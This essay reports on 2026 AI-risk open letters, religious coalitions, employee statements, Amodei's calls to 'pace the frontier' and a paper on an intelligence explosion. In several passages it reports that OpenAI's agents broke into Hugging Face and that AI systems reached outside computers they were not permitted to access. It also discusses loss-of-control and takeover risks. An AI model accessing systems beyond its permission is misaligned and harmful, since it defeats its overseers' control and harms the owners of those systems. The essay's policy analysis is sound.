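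Hinton went much further in a radio interview in January 2025. When Andrew Marr asked whether he thought consciousness had already arrived inside AI, he said yes. He gave a well-known thought experiment. If one of your brain cells were replaced with a tiny device that responded to signals in exactly the same way, you would presumably still be conscious. If the rest were then replaced one by one, it is hard to name the point at which your consciousness would disappear.

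The argument gives some reason to think that silicon can support consciousness. It doesn't show that today's chatbots are conscious, because a chatbot isn't a cell-by-cell copy of a brain. Developers train it to continue human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so it would probably describe feelings whether or not it had any. In 2023, 19 researchers, including Butlin and Bengio, checked AI systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidates, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

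Hinton followed the drafting of an appeal that denies AI any rights, eight months after saying that AI was already conscious. He might think that consciousness isn't enough for rights, or that the danger to people outweighs them. Both positions are defensible, but the appeal argues for neither. Birhane, by contrast, published an argument against robot rights in 2024 with Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale. They argued that machines are artefacts people make and use, not the kind of thing that could have rights, and that talk of robot rights mostly helps companies avoid responsibility.

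The pope is even more certain that AI is not conscious. He wrote in the encyclical that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and don't understand what they produce. One paragraph earlier, he wrote that fundamental aspects of how they work remain unknown, even to their designers. These statements are consistent if one believes that no machine could ever have a soul. For anyone who doesn't, not knowing how the systems work is a reason to be less certain that they lack feelings and understanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the encyclical "dodges in the deepest sense" by denying that AI really thinks or learns (The Verge, 2026).

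One possible compromise is for governments to protect AI systems without making them legal persons. Most countries already treat animals this way, as property that the law protects from cruelty. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in August 2025, when it let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. It said it was unsure whether the models could be harmed, but the precaution had few drawbacks.

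FLI's declaration contains a different compromise. FLI asks companies not to build AI that would deserve personhood, and so concedes that some AI might deserve it. The rule is sensible because it avoids a choice between wronging a conscious machine and giving up control of it. But nobody knows which designs would produce a being that deserves personhood, so companies would need the research that the consciousness scientists asked for in 2023 to follow the rule. If a company built such a machine by accident, the first half of the principle would still deny it personhood.

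### A wider coalition

Claims about human identity brought in groups that had seldom signed warnings about extinction. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Others, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, campaign mainly on the danger from superintelligence. All the organisations have endorsed the declaration's principle against a superintelligence race, at least in spirit.

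Outreach to religious groups started earlier. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* describes an open letter that two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in May 2025. They supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". In the text, which FLI hosts as *Christianity in the Age of AI*, they also warned that virtually all religions distrust a world in which nobody needs to work. That October, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome that also combined human dignity with human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

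Safety campaigners have deliberately encouraged this. FLI employs a liaison for American faith groups. Another organisation recruits pastors into what it calls "a coalition for human dignity", and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* explains why: "Pulpits reach where policy can't." The campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures for FLI's declaration, and its *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* puts jobs, children and billionaires well ahead of superintelligence. Polling from earlier years suggests this is the better strategy, since messages about jobs and children moved people more than messages about existential risk.

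Identity may not have been what persuaded each group. SAG-AFTRA's members earn their living from their faces and voices, so they had a financial reason to sign, and the evangelicals were worried about control from the start. The broader claims mainly gave people a reason to oppose fast AI development even if they didn't believe in superintelligence. By September 2026 some of them were asking for the same thing as the scientists. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic specialists on AI thought the recent calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

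The Nobel laureates who met at the pope's summer estate in July 2026 made the same connection. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, endorses efforts in the spirit of the pope's encyclical, and closes with Russell and Einstein's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". In 1955 that meant putting nation and creed aside in favor of what Americans and Russians had in common, and had nothing to do with how people differ from machines. The laureates seem to have kept the old meaning, since they warned of arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons but didn't discuss what makes human beings special.

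The religious argument can make the case for extinction risk harder to accept. Leo stresses that AI only imitates understanding, and a listener might easily conclude that an imitation can't outwit us. Safety campaigners need people to believe that it can. Both claims can be true, because a machine could defeat people without understanding anything in the pope's sense, just as a chess program beats a grandmaster without wanting to win. But a pastor who preaches only that AI imitates understanding may leave a congregation less worried about superintelligence than before.

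The coalition has also made little headway among people who build AI. When the pope presented the encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside him. In The Spokesman-Review's *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, Jeremy Nixon, who runs a well-known house for AI researchers in San Francisco, said Silicon Valley had paid attention only because Olah was there. He thought the Church had no position of its own on AI because it didn't understand the technology. He also noticed that the pope called AI fundamentally not human, while Olah seemed to hint at the opposite.

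## July to December 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

In 2024, thirteen AI company employees wrote a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, and six of them kept their names off it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement warning that AI development could outpace human control.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts. Amodei published an essay the same month, and 22 scientists and policy researchers wrote a paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research. In November, a group of critics signed a statement against Anthropic. Only the July and November texts are open letters. Coxon and Amodei wrote for themselves, and the 22 people who wrote the paper endorsed a long argument and its evidence, whereas those who signed the two letters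 agreed to a few sentences.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, they warned, AI may improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it, and society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow all of them together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

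The signatories wanted a way to slow down but didn't yet ask anyone to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. But in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow development.

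They didn't describe the tools either. One would probably measure how much of its research a company has handed over to AI. Another might let one country check that a rival had slowed down. Chinese and Western scientists had asked governments to fund research on this kind of check in 2024.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day of its release, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement's website showed 1,171 a day later, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text with 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The public petitions drew far more signatures, but only employees of leading AI companies could sign this statement.

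Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, which went further than the shared text and differed from one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted to slow it down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought American support was vital to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

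### A weaker demand than in 2023

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main signatories | Academics, executives and the public | Employees of leading AI companies |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | The US government, with other countries |
| What they should do | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop tools that could slow AI development |
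| When | Immediately, for at least six months | No date |

The 2026 request is much easier to grant. A government could meet the request as worded by funding a research programme on verification, even if no company ever slowed down. But the request also addresses a problem that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) left unsolved in 2023, when it asked for a "verifiable" pause without saying how anyone would verify it. Someone who believes a slowdown will be necessary in two years has good reason to start on the verification tools now, though anyone who thinks it is already necessary would find the request too slow.

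The subject had also changed since 2023, when FLI wanted to limit the power of the models that companies trained. The employees were more concerned about those models doing AI research, because a company could then make rapid progress in private before releasing anything.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

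The companies had little to lose, because the statement did not require them to do anything. It also fitted their claim that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The tools would be meant to help companies escape this by letting each one see whether its rivals were slowing too.

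The statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the day of the statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

The US government had also begun to interfere with product launches. Anthropic had suspended two new models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Fortune (2026) suggests this may explain the statement's careful wording. It may also help explain the companies' support, since a business that expects restrictions will usually prefer ones that also bind its competitors.

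Axios also set out the main objections to a slowdown. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could be very expensive even for people who have never used a chatbot. Companies and policymakers also feared that America would lose its lead to China, whose developers publish models that anyone can download and run. The fear about China is a good argument against slowing down alone, which the signatories also wanted to avoid. But it also means that their tools would have to work for more than a few American companies, because an agreement among those companies would be of limited use if other developers were only slightly behind.

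### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. The thread passed 150 million views within days.

He had worked in AI research at both companies for about three years in total, but only about four months at Anthropic. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares, and argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

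Several colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, though this figure is open to the same doubts as other estimates of its kind. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

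Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down.

### Speculation, publicity or honest fear

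Some experts thought the danger was a long way off. In *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match people's full range of abilities. Even if both are right, the employees could still have reason to worry, because a system that is excellent at programming and AI research but poor at much else might speed up progress.

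Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more dismissive. On 10 September he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with the government could reduce the harms. Michael was not neutral, since he had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. His appeal to the market also misses the employees' main point, that competition stops companies from slowing down.

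David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that Coxon's warning was coordinated. The partisan newsletter amuseonx argues the same in *Follow the Power*. The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and three people from AI safety organisations shared the thread within 15 minutes. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded some AI safety organisations, was an early investor in Anthropic. The newsletter admits that no document shows him directing a post. The timing suggests that somebody briefed the newspaper, as organisers of open letters routinely do, but that has no bearing on whether Coxon was sincere or correct.

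Sacks had a better point when he asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon published no internal documents and described no hidden incidents. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." His posts are useful evidence of what people inside the companies fear, but they don't give outsiders a new way to check whether the fear is justified.

Other sceptics called such warnings marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz replies that companies using them as marketing would encourage staff to talk about extinction, but current employees mostly keep quiet and the most worried ones feel they have to resign first. He mentions Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. People who give up a job or shares lose money, so they are unlikely to be advertising their former employer.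 The reply is weaker for executives who give the same warnings and stay.

### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, partly because it was starting to help build its successors. The other was the July break-in, which had shown what agents might do without permission. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the wrong goals could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

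He didn't want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and tests its models.
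2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators would not slow anything down by themselves, but they would make a rival more likely to believe a promise to slow down. The legal difficulty in the second step is probably competition law, since companies that agree to limit what they develop can look like a cartel.

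The third step is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's position. He said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States was offering to slow AI development on terms that would preserve its lead. That gives China a reason to refuse, though an agreement is still possible, since rivals have limited weapons while competing in other ways.

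Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding releases would do little about the danger Amodei had described, since the July break-in came from systems still in testing.

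Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's delay of one of its models over safety and security concerns. This is a fair description of how companies usually handle an unsafe product, but it relies on each company noticing the problem in time and being willing to delay. Meta's chief AI scientist had signed a statement saying that competition made slowing down alone very difficult.

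### The paper on an intelligence explosion

The employees asserted that automated research might speed up AI, but their three-paragraph statement was too short to include the evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out that evidence in September in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it as a working paper from two AI policy research groups.

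They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. They estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as it does today, a single leading company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

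But research usually gets harder as scientists use up the easy ideas. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Each further doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the last one, so it comes sooner only if the workforce has more than doubled. A simplified calculation gives these results:

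| r | Growth of the AI workforce | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 0.87 times as long |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | 0.54 times as long |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

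The authors acknowledge that these are large assumptions. The estimates of r come from limited historical data. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments must grow along with the largest models, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, so improvement on a five-week timescale would have to come mostly from adjusting existing models or training new ones far more efficiently, and nobody knows how far either method can go.

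There is stronger evidence that AI is taking over research than there is about what will happen next. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026. By its own measurement, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. But Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an explosion, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

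The paper warns that dangers could arrive faster than protection against them, though it does not predict extinction. For example, AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The paper also says that people who do less of the research will find it harder to notice when something is wrong, and that a state or company with a sudden lead could escape the usual checks on its power.

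They want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does, how companies supervise it and what goes wrong. They also want information on how companies divide research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help to estimate r. These proposals are more useful to an official than the July statement, because they describe what one of its unspecified tools would measure. The reports would be useful even if no explosion came, since they could show that the fear was exaggerated.

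### Company pauses and the summer's incidents

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted some outside security tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended most other work in which its most capable models use tools, and shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

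The security incidents explain these pauses much better than the letters do. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their systems had reached outside computers they were not supposed to access, or after internal tests had gone badly. The employees had asked only for tools that governments might use later. The pauses also qualify the employees' claim about competition, because they show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks when it is afraid of its own models. They don't show that it could do so for a year while its rivals carried on.

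The two influences on politics are harder to separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that as the summer's incidents accumulated, American legislators from both parties proposed letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz writes that a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already convinced Casar of the danger. Mowshowitz also writes that attention to AI risk kept accelerating after the July break-in, and that Coxon's resignation was the tipping point.

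Polling suggests that public attention to AI, at least, rose suddenly in September. The pollster David Shor found that AI's prominence among voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In his figures, 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, said that about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one representative.

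The July statement's clearest contribution may be the phrase "pace the frontier", which Amodei and Altman both used in September. It let them support slowing down without using the word "pause", which people associated with the failed demand of 2023. Amodei had signed the statement, though, so it may have reflected his thinking as much as shaped it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

President Trump refused to slow AI down. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

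On 29 September he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". External auditing resembles Amodei's first step, but an auditor who inspects a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. The accord does not address the pace of development.

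Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the American government had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. These plans are the closest any government has come to the international effort that the employees requested, and a channel for incidents could be useful during an emergency. But the employees wanted tools for slowing AI development, and Trump had ruled out slowing it. The summer's incidents would also have given both governments an obvious reason to talk even if nobody had signed a letter.

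### The statement against Anthropic

Americans voted in the congressional elections on 3 November. Later that month the argument turned to whether Anthropic deserved its reputation.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the "MisAnthropic Statement". It had at least 80 signatories, according to The National. The statement said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In 2023 Amodei had signed the center's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

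The signatories agreed on very little else. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) lists Soares and FLI's Max Tegmark, who want to stop the race, alongside Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want AI to advance faster. Steven Pinker also signed, as did the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist.

Their most specific complaint was about Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if that meant pausing alone. It dropped the promise in February 2026. It now says it would consider a delay if it were in the lead and thought its own progress would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of AI development. That may be true, but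 Anthropic's competitors could make the same argument, and a promise that applies only to the leader is of little use when several companies are almost level.

The evidence for the charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic had resisted bills in California and New York and had privately favoured letting federal rules override state ones. Anthropic had cautiously come to support SB 1047 after California's legislators amended it, and in 2025 it supported the weaker SB 53. But in October 2026 a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei answered critics by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model, refusing to sell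 to Chinese-owned companies and resisting the Pentagon.

Some critics of Anthropic refused to sign. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought the text was too strong. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that other organisations had agreed in private but feared losing funding or relationships. The signatories had interests too, since Igor Babuschkin had co-founded xAI, a direct competitor. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, accused both sides of wanting to take power from ordinary people and give it to a central authority. Hendrycks responded to doubts about his coalition by saying that its members agreed on almost nothing except that Anthropic's talk of safety contradicted its pursuit of more powerful systems.

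Anthropic's own documents make that contradiction hard to dismiss. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors in a filing that a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps build the next, could give it a competitive advantage. Two months earlier, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason to slow down. He could reply that a company that isn't in the lead has less influence over the rules, but the filing shows how much money now depends on the process the employees warned about.

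The sale went ahead despite the statement, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The signatories hadn't asked investors to do anything specific, and investors had only a day to react.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published in November, Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how societies govern it.

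In a reply dated 2 December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state law, but he doubts the optimism behind the principles. Having a careful company near the front helps if careful engineering can make AI safe, because others may copy its methods, but if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, that company also gives its rivals a reason to go faster. Amodei's two essays and the July statement leave open which of these is true. In December, Congress had still not passed a law that would let anyone slow the companies down.
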